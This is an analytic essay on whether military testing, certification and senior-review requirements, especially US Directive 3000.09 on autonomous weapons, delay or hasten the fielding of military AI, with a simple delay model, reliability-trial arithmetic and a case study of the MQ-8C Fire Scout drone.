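# Do Testing and Certification Requirements Slow or Speed Military AI?

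## What assurance is, and how it can delay or hasten fielding

In military procurement, assurance is the evidence that a system will do what it should and will not do what it should not, and the process of producing that evidence. Armed forces ask for it before they give troops new weapons or software. Most of it comes from test and evaluation, which means running trials of the system and judging the results, both before and after it enters service. Some of it ends in certification, a formal decision by an authority that the system meets a stated standard. Armed forces required assurance long before artificial intelligence (AI), but AI makes it harder to provide because a trained model learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules that an engineer wrote and can check line by line.

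The US Department of Defense (DoD), also called the Department of War since 2025, still uses AI mostly for narrow jobs such as sorting data for intelligence, targeting and logistics, according to *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026). DoD leaders want to use much more AI soon. Steckler counts testing as one of eight barriers, along with immature technology, military culture, bureaucracy, politics, weak industry, fitting new tools into units, and the pace of human decisions. Because the decisive tests come late in a programme, they often reveal problems that began elsewhere, which makes it easy to blame the tests for those problems.

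Speed can also mean how soon a system is fielded or how soon it is adopted. Fielding is the delivery of a system to military units for operational use. Adoption is regular use by the people the system was meant for, which may never follow fielding.

### From contract to unit

Suppose the US Army signs a contract for a small armed drone that uses an onboard camera and a trained model to recognise vehicles. Once a soldier launches it, the drone can select and attack a target without further intervention by an operator, which makes it an autonomous weapon system under US policy. It must pass up to six checks, several of them at the same time.

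Developmental testing starts first. Engineers from the company and the Army test the drone during design to find and fix faults and to check it against its specification. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, sets the rules for autonomous weapons. The military department that develops the weapon must carry out the tests, and the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering oversees and evaluates them. The programme's managers decide fault by fault whether the design is ready to go on, so there is seldom a single verdict at this stage.

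Operational testing checks whether typical soldiers can make the drone work under realistic combat conditions. Its legal basis is *Title 10* of the U.S. Code, the federal law on the armed forces. Under section 4171, a major weapons programme may not go beyond low-rate initial production until it has completed its initial operational tests. (The Code defines low-rate production as the smallest quantity needed to supply articles for those tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output.) The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office (DOT&E) oversees this testing independently of the programmes, must approve the test plan in writing. After the tests, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress on whether they were adequate and whether the items are effective and suitable for combat. The contractor's employees may not help conduct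 the tests, except in roles they would also fill in war, and an assessment based on simulation alone does not count as operational testing. The Code also bars major missile and munitions programmes from full production before realistic lethality testing.

The statute holds back only full production, and only for major programmes. The department can put a system into operation before the Director has reported, in which case the report must follow as soon as practicable. Steckler describes the law as requiring field tests of all weapons, but the words he quotes come from the definition of operational testing. A cheap drone would probably fall outside the restriction on production, and the service's own test agency would decide how many to buy for testing. Directive 3000.09 fills part of the gap by requiring developmental and operational testing of every autonomous weapon, however it is procured.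 However, the directive is policy, so the department can change it.

The Army must then have lawyers review whether the weapon is consistent with domestic and international law, above all the law of war. The service's airworthiness authority must also certify that the drone is safe to fly; a ground robot would need a safety certification instead. The drone's software needs an authority to operate, the security approval required to run on a US military network. An authorising official, who answers for the risk to that network, grants or refuses it. Steckler reports that the Pentagon has been moving duties that several teams used to share, including airworthiness and cybersecurity, to a single executive for each portfolio of weapons.

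Some autonomous weapons also need senior review. The Under Secretary for Policy, the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and another under secretary must approve these weapons before formal development and again before fielding. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days.

How easily a requirement can be waived depends a good deal on whether Congress or the Pentagon set it. The AI strategy that Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth issued in January 2026 created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI, as GovCIO Media reported in *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The board cannot waive the production bar in section 4171 or the law of war, but it seems able to waive much of what the imagined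 drone must clear before it reaches its unit.

### The case against the gates, and the case for them

Hegseth argues that military AI is a race against rivals. He wrote in the Department of War's 2026 strategy that "speed wins" and that the department has more to fear from moving too slowly than from "imperfect alignment", which presumably means AI that does not quite do what its makers and users intend. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes both lines. In a speech the same month, he named authority to operate, and test and evaluation, among the barriers that the department now treats as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. In November 2026 he reissued guidance meant to reform the approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons. Vincent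 (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, described those processes as historically lengthy.

On this view, each month spent on testing or certification is a month in which an enemy who skipped it has the weapon and is learning from its use. The loss is greater than the delay itself, because the side that fields a weapon first also improves it first. Testing is also expensive. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that it accounts for 21 percent of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. These figures measure spending, however, and an expensive test does not necessarily delay fielding.

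*The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* argues, by contrast, that cutting corners on testing can slow adoption. It was written by Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former directors of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office. Soldiers who receive a powerful new tool with little evidence behind it may use it "gingerly or not at all". Hidden faults then surface in the field, the unit stops using the tool, and the time saved on testing is lost. Schmidt and Guertin want the Pentagon to regard independent testing as "an enabler of speed".

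The F-35 fighter programme supports the claim that faults cost more to fix when they are found late. Some of its combat trials were too dangerous or too expensive to fly, so the programme needed a simulator that decision-makers could trust. The first design failed and the builders had to start again. By the time the simulator worked, the programme had produced more than 1,000 aircraft, and the faults that operational testing then revealed cost more to fix than they would have earlier. The programme built those aircraft while waiting for permission to build at full rate, which also shows how little an unfinished test may hold back production.

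There is less evidence for the claim about trust. Schmidt and Guertin offer reasons and examples but do not count the systems that went unused for lack of testing, and as former directors they have some stake in the office's worth. Steckler adds that in 2024, while the US Navy was fighting Houthi forces off Yemen, a warship's captain delayed installing an AI-based software update because of doubts about using it in combat. The story comes from one unnamed defence official, and Steckler attributes the doubts to a lack of doctrine and training, so it is unclear whether more trials would have persuaded the captain. Long experience with a system can also lead people to decide against using it. Steckler reports that the Army's Shadow drone had flown hundreds of thousands of hours by the time the Army paired it with Apache helicopters, but some units still left it behind when they deployed because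 they had more reliable and more lethal alternatives.

### When a test saves time

Both sides could be right about different systems, and simple algebra shows when. Suppose a programme can either test its drone first or field it at once. Let *p* be the chance that the drone has a flaw serious enough to keep it from being a working capability until someone repairs it. If the programme fields the drone at once, repairing such a flaw delays the working capability by *L* months, so the expected delay is *p* × *L*.

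If the programme tests first, it spends *T* months whatever happens. Testing finds an existing flaw with probability *d*, and the repair then adds *E* months. With probability 1 − *d* the flaw slips through and costs *L* months after all. The expected delay is now

*T* + *p* × [*d* × *E* + (1 − *d*) × *L*].

Comparing the two, testing shortens the time to a working capability when

*T* < *d* × *p* × (*L* − *E*).

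Suppose, for illustration, that testing takes 6 months and finds every flaw (*d* = 1), and that a repair takes 24 months after fielding but 6 before. If the chance of a serious flaw (*p*) is 0.4, the right-hand side is 7.2 months, and testing saves 1.2 months on average. If the chance is 0.2, the right-hand side falls to 3.6 months, and testing adds 2.4 months on average. Testing breaks even when one system in three has a serious flaw. If tests catch only 80 percent of flaws, they take slightly more time than they save, even at *p* = 0.4.

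*T* includes only test time on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the programme's finishing date. Three months of trials add nothing to *T* if the factory is still waiting for motors during that time. But a three-month wait for a test range may add the full three months without finding any flaws. Shortening queues therefore lowers only *T*, while cancelling trials also lowers *d*.

The gap between *L* and *E* is what differs most from one kind of weapon to another. For a fighter aircraft, a late repair can mean reworking hundreds of airframes. For a cheap drone whose software its makers can replace over a weekend, *L* might be 3 months and *E* 1 month, so a test longer than 2 months would lose time even if a flaw were certain. Steckler similarly argues that advanced platforms probably warrant years of evaluation, while forces can test expendable, software-driven drones in the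 field and update them quickly.

The model treats a flawed drone as worthless until it is repaired. This understates the case for speed, because an army under attack may be glad of a drone that works half the time. The model also leaves out the people a flawed weapon kills, and it leaves out distrust that outlasts the repair unless that is added to *L*. The biggest problem is that nobody knows *p* before testing, and a programme office that is sure of its product will guess low.

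### Why high reliability is slow to prove

The length of *T* depends partly on how much certainty the Army wants, because more certainty requires more trials. Suppose testers want 95 percent confidence that the drone attacks the wrong object in fewer than 1 mission in 100. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 percent, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure would be 0.99 to the power *n*. Testers need that chance to be 5 percent or less, so that a drone with that failure rate would be unlikely to pass. This takes 299 trials with no failures. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence takes 2,995.

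At five trials a week, 299 trials take a little over a year and 2,995 take eleven and a half years. A single failure raises the smaller requirement to 473 trials. Even a drone whose true failure rate is half the permitted 1 percent has only about a 22 percent chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble wartime conditions. Three hundred flights over the same dry range in the same light provide little evidence of how the drone will perform in snow, in smoke or against an enemy using plywood decoys.

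Simulation can supply thousands of trials, but they count as evidence only if the simulator is faithful to reality. Building such a simulator can take a long time, as it did for the F-35 programme. Schmidt and Guertin favour automated tests that run with every change to the software, but they concede that the tools for realistic automated testing are still close to prototypes.

This arithmetic applies to one fixed version of the drone. Retraining a model on new data adjusts the numerical weights that produce its behaviour, which can also change how it behaves in cases the new data don't cover. Steckler describes what researchers call a seesaw effect, in which autonomous vehicles trained on crash data learned evasive manoeuvres so aggressive that they crashed more. So 299 clean trials of the old model are evidence about the new one only as far as the two behave alike, and testers have to check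 that too.

Under Directive 3000.09, the amount of testing required after the initial operational tests depends on the change. Every change must be verified and tested enough to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded, with automated tools where feasible. New operating states require additional trials, and some changes may require repeating operational tests of the whole system. If the algorithms change so much that they fall outside the earlier approval, a weapon subject to senior review needs new approval. Yet the directive also requires testers to confirm that the algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly on new data. These demands are in tension, because an army that retrains its drone every month to keep up with enemy camouflage, but needs sixty weeks for full trials, will always be using a version that has not completed them.

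### What would count as evidence

If a testing or certification requirement slowed a programme, its dates should show that the system, money and production line were otherwise ready, that fielding waited only for the requirement to be met, and that the wait was longer than the time saved by catching any problems. A comparison with a similar system that met lighter requirements, arrived sooner and worked as well would be stronger evidence. Long testing by itself proves little. THAAD, a US missile-defence system, began tests in 1995 and reached the field only in 2008, but Steckler reports that it failed its tests for years and that its manufacturer blamed rushed development and quality control.

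Evidence that testing sped up fielding must show either that it found a fault that would have taken more time later than the test and early repair took together, or that users adopted a system because of its test results after avoiding a comparable one without them. A list of faults found in testing is not enough, because engineers might have fixed them just as fast in the field. Commanders' statements that they value testing are weaker evidence than what their units then did.

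Displacement occurs when strict assurance causes deployment to shift from the actor that requires it to one with weaker assurance. It is the hardest of the three to establish, because it requires evidence that a customer or mission would otherwise have gone to the strict actor, that an actor with weaker assurance took it instead, and that the standards were the reason rather than price, supply or politics. For example, a state that sells poorly tested drones to a buyer who never considered American ones has not displaced American sales.

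## The US directive on autonomous weapons, 2012 to 2026

Senior review is the only check on the imagined Army drone that exists because the weapon is autonomous. If American rules have held back autonomous weapons in particular, the effect should show up in the history of that review. The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023), an advocacy group that wants a treaty restricting such weapons, says no other country had published so detailed a policy at the time. The Pentagon replaced the text in January 2023, and President Donald Trump ordered another update in June 2026. The Pentagon says no weapon required senior review in the directive's first six years.

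### What counts as autonomous

The directive classifies weapons by who picks the target. An autonomous weapon picks its own, while a semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has picked. Under the glossary's definition, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile that an operator fires at one tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself for the last few kilometres. A drone that searches for any tank of a given model and destroys it is autonomous.

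Machine learning plays no part in these definitions. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, which Gregory Allen wrote for the think tank CSIS in 2022, gives the example of the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone. It circles for up to nine hours until it detects a signal that matches its library of enemy radars, then attacks the source, all of which conventional software can handle. Conversely, the directive excludes unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system, so it cannot have slowed the intelligence and logistics software that makes up much of today's military AI.

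The directive requires every weapon's design to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase is deliberately loose. The *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a "flexible term" because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. A commander can meet the standard by assessing the area and deciding to launch, after which the weapon may operate alone. As the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out, the standard does not require a "human in the loop", such as the operator who selects the targets for a semi-autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch objects that neither edition of the directive explains what level is appropriate or who decides.

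The testing rules are nearly as open-ended. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts, and that it finishes its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. The weapon must also be robust enough to "minimize" failures, which the glossary explains as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The directive gives no failure rate and leaves minimum thresholds to be set through work that the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees. It therefore doesn't specify whether the drone needs 299 trials without a failure or 2,995.

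### Who signs, and which weapons are exempt

The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part in both senior reviews. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the review before formal development, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the one before fielding. The officials verify seven points each time. In the first review they look mostly at plans, checking whether the design allows for human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets, whether adequate tests are planned, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review. Before fielding they look for results, including trials under realistic conditions, a finished legal review and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct bad behaviour. The directive sets no deadline for a decision.

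The directive requires approval fairly late. Outside the largest programmes, formal development begins after the preliminary design review. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who oversaw the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive does not cover science and technology work. The trade outlet Breaking Defense described that phase as running from the laboratory to field experiments. The Army could therefore build and fly prototypes of its drone for years before it needed approval.

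The 2023 edition includes a flow chart with four questions. A yes to any of them sends the weapon on to the ordinary procurement rules:

- Does an earlier approval already cover the weapon, or do its makers intend it only for semi-autonomous use?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends crewed platforms or installations against sudden or massed attack, and fires only at equipment?
- Is it an operator-supervised system that defends uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and again fires only at equipment?
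- Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment?

Suppose a gun guards an airbase against drones, and no earlier approval covers it. In automatic mode it tracks, chooses and shoots incoming drones faster than a person could, while a soldier at a console can stop it. The directive defines this as an autonomous weapon. But the gun is exempt from the senior approvals because a soldier supervises it, it fires at equipment, and it protects an occupied base from an attack that leaves no time for deliberation. The programme must document why the gun is exempt, once before formal development and again before fielding. The gun must still pass its tests and a legal review.

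No earlier approval covers the Army's drone, and it chooses its own targets from a class of vehicles, attacks rather than defends, and carries explosives. For these four reasons, its programme needs three signatures before formal development and three more before fielding.

A modest design change would alter that result. If the drone showed its operator a picture and waited for the operator to mark one vehicle, it would be semi-autonomous and exempt, as long as it had no other mode designed to select targets without the operator. But the drone would then depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam.

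The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review "in cases of urgent military need", a phrase the directive does not define, at the request of any official who would otherwise conduct it. Human Rights Watch counts this among the directive's "significant loopholes", since it would allow the Pentagon to field even a weapon that targets people without the approvals meant to restrain it. The group wants limits on waivers and openness about their use. But the waiver covers only the approvals and the points that officials verify for them. Other parts of the directive, which the waiver does not mention, also require testing and legal review. The waiver limits how long senior review could delay a weapon needed urgently in a war, provided an official requests it.

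### What changed in 2023

Before 2023, the Department of Defense had amended the 2012 text only once, in 2017, to update titles and references. The 2023 edition kept the structure but changed many details.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who approve | Under Secretary for Policy; Under Secretary for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics; Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under Secretary for Policy; Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs; one of two other under secretaries, depending on the stage |
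| Points they verify | Five before development, six before fielding | Seven before each |
| Exempt defensive weapons | Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and platforms and do not select humans as targets | Supervised weapons that fire at equipment, including remote networked defences and weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles |
| Lost radio link | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not select new targets by themselves | No separate rule |
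| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" that the weapon performs | To give "sufficient confidence" that it performs |
| Changes to an approved weapon | No rule on new senior review | New review if the changes go substantially beyond the earlier approval |
| Help for programme managers | None | Flow chart and an advisory working group |

A few of these changes add work for the officials, who now have to consider risks to non-targets and, for weapons that use AI, consistency with the ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. Others reduce the work, including a new exemption for uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that in this exemption "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". A robot dog carrying supplies could have an autonomous cannon for its own protection without senior approval. If it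 wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them, even though tanks usually have people inside.

"Sufficient confidence" is weaker wording than "ensure", as Human Rights Watch argues, but testers could not have met the older standard, because no finite number of trials can ensure that a trained model never fails. The group also worries that a new definition of "unintended engagement" covers force against the wrong target but not other unintended harm, such as damage to civilian infrastructure. This seems overstated, because the full definition in the Department of Defense's 2023 text includes unacceptable levels of collateral damage.

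The rule on changes to approved weapons partly addresses a problem Allen had raised the year before. He warned that approval, already difficult, could become impossible if a weapon had to go back to the under secretaries each time its model was retrained. He proposed that the officials instead approve the update process: how the programme gathers new training data, how it tests each update, and which new features would trigger another review. He noted that car regulators handle software updates in a similar way. The 2023 edition doesn't go that far, but it calls for another review only when a weapon's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures "substantially differ" from those already approved. It does not define "substantially".

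### The record of reviews

In March 2019 a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that the directive had not yet required any weapon to go through senior review. The outlet later noted that this could mean either that no proposed weapon had met the criteria or that any that did had received a waiver. The Congressional Research Service favoured the first explanation. Its analysts, quoted by Human Rights Watch, wrote that they knew of no weapon that had gone through the review, because they knew of no American programme to develop a lethal autonomous weapon. In 2022 Allen wrote that no Pentagon organisation had "even tried".

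The Pentagon then stopped answering questions about weapon reviews. At a briefing for civil society groups on 30 January 2023, five days after the new edition took effect, an official declined to comment on individual weapons. The department gave reporters the same answer for months, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*. The one exception was in August, when a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told the outlet at a conference, "We have started that process", and added that the details were classified. The remark doesn't show whether any weapon had been approved or even formally submitted.

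Since then there have been only hints about whether the United States has lethal autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022) said that the country had none in its inventory. By January 2025 the same primer said only that the country was "not known" to have any. The primer must have been excluding the exempt defensive weapons, since the Navy's Aegis ships and the Army's Patriot batteries have long had automatic modes that choose their own targets. The March edition of *Defense Primer* (2026) still described lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development".

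The defence act for fiscal 2025 requires yearly reports to Congress's defence committees through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The next year's act amended that requirement with a section titled "Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09", which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists as enacted. These requirements partly address Human Rights Watch's complaint about secrecy, but only for members of Congress.

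### Why no weapon reached review

Up to 2019, at least, senior review probably did not delay any programme, because no reviews took place. There was nothing to review because the programmes were still experiments, which need no approval. Breaking Defense reported that this was true of the most advanced autonomous programmes even in 2023, including the Air Force's uncrewed combat aircraft and the Navy's Sea Hunter ship. If the technology was not ready, the directive slowed nothing. But the lack of reviews does not rule out the possibility that the directive deterred people from proposing weapons.

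Allen found signs of such avoidance among officers. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, then in charge of capabilities and requirements at the Pentagon's joint counter-drone office, said that policy required a human "within the decision cycle" to authorise an engagement. Allen responded, "He is simply wrong." The directive contains no such rule, and it expressly exempts many of the defensive weapons that Pelini's office existed to obtain. Two months later General Mike Murray, head of Army Futures Command, which plans the service's modernisation, said that a human must be involved in any decision to make a lethal attack on a person. He thought this was "well within our current policies". The trade publication Breaking Defense also misread the directive, describing the requirement as official policy when it reported his remarks.

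Pelini's case is the more telling of the two because an officer who writes requirements will not ask industry for a function he believes policy forbids. Murray was partly describing where he himself would draw the line, so a correct reading of the policy might not have changed his view. Still, Allen does not name a weapon that anyone abandoned, and two officers are too few to show how common such misreadings are. He also treats the absence of attempts to pass the review as perhaps the strongest proof of its rigor. This inference is weak, since there would also be no attempts if nobody had a weapon to submit.

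If misreading did deter proposals, the Pentagon's failure to explain its demand for evidence was more to blame than the demand itself. The remedy would be a clearer procedure, and several experts thought the 2023 edition provided one. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that it was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because they could now see what they would have to do. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who led the group that drafted the 2012 text, said the old version had not explained whom to approach or how to start a review. Mary Wareham, the founding coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, agreed that the new edition "facilitates US development of autonomous weapons systems", but she found this alarming. Since a supporter and an opponent of such weapons expect the same effect, it is more likely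 that the text does make approval easier.

It is unclear whether the new edition led to proposals. The official's August 2023 statement that the process had started came seven months after the new edition took effect, which fits the green-light argument. But drones were also improving quickly and the war in Ukraine was creating demand for them, so proposals might have come anyway. The flow chart did not end the confusion either. In June 2026 NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted a Pentagon official as saying that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. The official may only have meant to reassure the public, but a programme manager who took the statement literally would still conclude that the drone was forbidden.

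Programmes may also have designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. They had a clear incentive, since a drone needs six fewer signatures if an operator marks each target. Their schedules would then show no delay, and might even look faster. But a weapon that needs its operator is least useful when the enemy is jamming the link, which is when the Congressional Research Service says autonomous weapons would be most valuable.

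No public source identifies a programme that made this choice. A designer might also keep the operator for other reasons, such as distrust of the software or the wishes of commanders. But the Pentagon may hold the evidence to settle the question. The 2023 directive calls for a written record each time a programme determines that its weapon is exempt, and an auditor could compare those records with earlier designs. If programmes repeatedly added operator controls late in the design, with no test result to explain them, that would be strong evidence that the directive had shaped the weapons.

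### The update that Trump ordered

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". It gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and called for yearly reviews of the directive after that. Previously, the Pentagon had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years.

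Three months after the deadline, no updated text appears to be public. The Pentagon has meanwhile continued to plan an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would put its scattered drone efforts under one headquarters and is due to reach initial capability by October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports milestones from an internal memo of 30 November, none of which is a new directive. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have written it but not released it. A 2023 law requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so Congress might learn of a change before the public does.

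It is therefore impossible to tell how the update changes testing or senior review, but the memorandum limits the options somewhat. The updated directive must be consistent with its order to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and with its requirement for "rigorous" measures, including testing, evaluation, validation and verification, to assure that AI systems are reliable. The memorandum also gave officials 120 days to submit standard testing methods for national security AI, and it asked for plans for an AI test range if Congress provides the money. Both could shorten testing without reducing what it finds, because each programme would be spared having to invent its own methods or wait for a place to use them. The memorandum never mentions senior review, so an update could abolish the approvals and still comply.

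Annual review could itself cause delays. If a drone took three years to go from formal development to fielding, the rules could change three times between its two approvals, and engineers might have to redo work that had met the earlier rules. On the other hand, Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI could be out of date within six months. A yearly review would at least give the Pentagon regular chances to decide what "substantially differ" means for a retrained model.

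Several people who know the directive well want only modest changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them, at a time when people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Allen and the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up, had reached a similar view of the 2012 text. Horowitz, who has since left the Pentagon, told NOTUS that his team drafted the current version to adapt to new technologies. He is not very worried about the update, because he trusts the military to want weapons that work. He has an interest in defending his own text, but there is some evidence for his position. The known problems have come from people misunderstanding the rules, and a wholesale rewrite could cause new misunderstandings.

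Some members of Congress are less willing to trust the Pentagon with the decision. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what was being considered in the update, and had received no reply when NOTUS spoke to him. The Senate Armed Services Committee had by then approved a draft fiscal 2027 defence act that would put the existing review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's Republican majority accepted the text, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The draft act had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS reported on it that month.

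The draft would also add a requirement that weapons have a way for a person to intervene or end an attack, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. DOT&E would have to ensure that the weapons work as expected in realistic conditions, even though the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds. A new repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Some of these additions could slow programmes that the present directive does not slow. For example, engineers may struggle to record a trained model's "logic" in a form that an investigator could use, because it is spread across millions of numerical weights.

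Putting the review into law would also change who could remove it. The Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board, which cannot waive statutes, would lose any power it has over senior review, and no annual update could drop the approvals. But the Pentagon would have less freedom to fix the process. If retrained weapons had to go back for approval too often, the Pentagon might have to wait for the next defence act to make a change that now takes the Deputy Secretary's signature.

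## The Fire Scout helicopter and what audits say causes delay

No public record shows senior review delaying a weapon. Ordinary testing offers far more history to examine because it applies to nearly everything the US armed forces buy, autonomous or not. The MQ-8C Fire Scout is a useful case because it was meant to meet an urgent need but still took eight years to enter service. The Navy bought this uncrewed helicopter for its littoral combat ships, which are small warships for coastal waters. The Fire Scout relied on conventional software and human operators rather than modern AI, but it needed the same kinds of radio link, camera and cyber protection that an AI-controlled drone would need.

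### Eight years for an urgent helicopter

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2011 | US forces declare an urgent need |
| 2012 | The Navy awards the contract to Northrop Grumman |
| 2013 | The MQ-8C makes its first flight |
| Fiscal 2017 | The programme wins approval to start production |
| April 2018 to March 2019 | The Navy runs operational tests |
| June 2019 | The Navy declares the helicopter ready for operations |
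| September 2019 | DOT&E reports that it is not effective, suitable or secure |
| March 2024 | The Navy stops testing a radar upgrade |
| August 2024 | DOT&E reports that the upgraded version is not effective or suitable |
| Fiscal 2024 to 2026 | The Navy's planned period for disposing of the fleet |

The operational tests consisted of 35 flights and 192 hours of operating time, according to DOT&E. The helicopter stayed up much longer than its smaller predecessor, the MQ-8B, and never had to return automatically because it lost its control link. But it broke down too often, its camera produced poor images, and the data link that carried its video was unreliable. Operators had too much to do, and the supply system for spare parts was not yet fully developed.

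DOT&E sent these findings to Congress three months after the Navy declared the helicopter ready. The Navy finished buying all 38 aircraft in that fiscal year, leaving no further production for the report to delay. According to Aviation Week's *DOD Deems MQ-8C Not Operationally Effective, Suitable*, the Navy said it would make fixes before the first deployment. Northrop Grumman told FlightGlobal that the June declaration showed how much the helicopter had improved. The declaration is weak evidence of improvement, because the Navy made it itself and DOT&E's later report still found serious faults.

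The Navy then added a radar for finding ships beyond the horizon. Navy testers ended trials of this version before completing the agreed plan because they thought they had enough data, according to DOT&E's *MQ-8C Fire Scout* (2024). DOT&E disagreed but asked for no more tests because the Navy was already getting rid of the aircraft. DOT&E still rated the basic helicopter as not secure against cyberattack, five years after first reporting the problem.

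### Testing time and repair time

Operational testing took about one of the eight years between the urgent request and the Navy's declaration. Flying took up 192 hours of that year, equivalent to eight days of continuous operation. The Navy announced in July 2018 that the ship and the test squadron had completed the trials, according to Unmanned Systems Technology's *Fire Scout UAS Completes Initial Operational Test and Evaluation* (2018), but DOT&E dates the end of testing to March 2019. It is unclear how much of the time in between went to further trials and how much to waiting.

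The longer delays came earlier, and most of them began with the MQ-8B. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) found that the Fire Scout's full-rate production had slipped by more than six years. Operational tests were due in June 2009, but developmental testing had found a mission-ending failure every 15.1 hours on average, when the requirement was at least 30. The aircraft also gave a false alarm about every 48 minutes. The programme postponed the operational tests to fix these faults. Software also took longer than planned, and the number of major versions grew from four in the 2005 plan to nine by 2011.

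For several years, fielding the Fire Scout delayed its testing more than the reverse. The next test date, in September 2011, slipped because the Navy was already using the aircraft. It had sent Fire Scouts to Afghanistan and kept others at sea off the Horn of Africa almost continuously, and the deployed aircraft got spare parts first. The programme's only shipboard control station was also at sea with the deployed ships, according to the 2011 edition of DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays*. The switch to the MQ-8C then pushed operational tests back to fiscal 2015, and they did not begin until 2018.

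The Navy used the MQ-8B before finishing its tests, and DOT&E reported that two were lost in April 2012. Operators deliberately ditched one after trouble with the system for recovering it to the ship, and the other crashed in Afghanistan. Finishing the tests first might not have prevented either loss, and commanders may have thought the surveillance was worth the risk.

The Navy also tried a quicker kind of test. In May and June 2015, it assessed a radar-equipped MQ-8B from land, although the aircraft was meant to support operations at sea. DOT&E (2016) warned that the result may have been overly optimistic. In the delay model, a shorter test saves less time than it appears to if it misses more faults.

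The Fire Scout's main faults could affect any drone. Even an excellent target-recognition model would be little use with blurred images, and an operator could not check its choices over a link that kept dropping out. But the Fire Scout provides no evidence about how to test a trained model, or how often to repeat the tests after retraining.

### The Pentagon's count of late programmes

The Fire Scout is one of 115 late programmes in DOT&E's 2014 study. The office selected programmes from the 320 then on its oversight list that had slipped by at least six months and whose full-rate production decision fell after 2000, leaving out a few classified cases. It then compared each programme's schedules from different years and recorded the reasons for the slip. Most programmes had slipped for more than one reason.

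| Reason that contributed to delay | Programmes | Share of 115 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing found a fault that needed fixing | 87 | 76% |
| Funding, scheduling or management | 72 | 63% |
| Manufacturing, software development or integration | 61 | 53% |
| Problems in running the tests | 26 | 23% |

None of the 26 programmes in the last row was late for that reason alone. Typical problems were an unavailable ship, too few targets or a busy test range. Sixteen of the 26 were Navy programmes, mainly because realistic tests at sea need ships and crews that are often busy elsewhere. The Fire Scout is one of the 16 because its aircraft were unavailable for testing.

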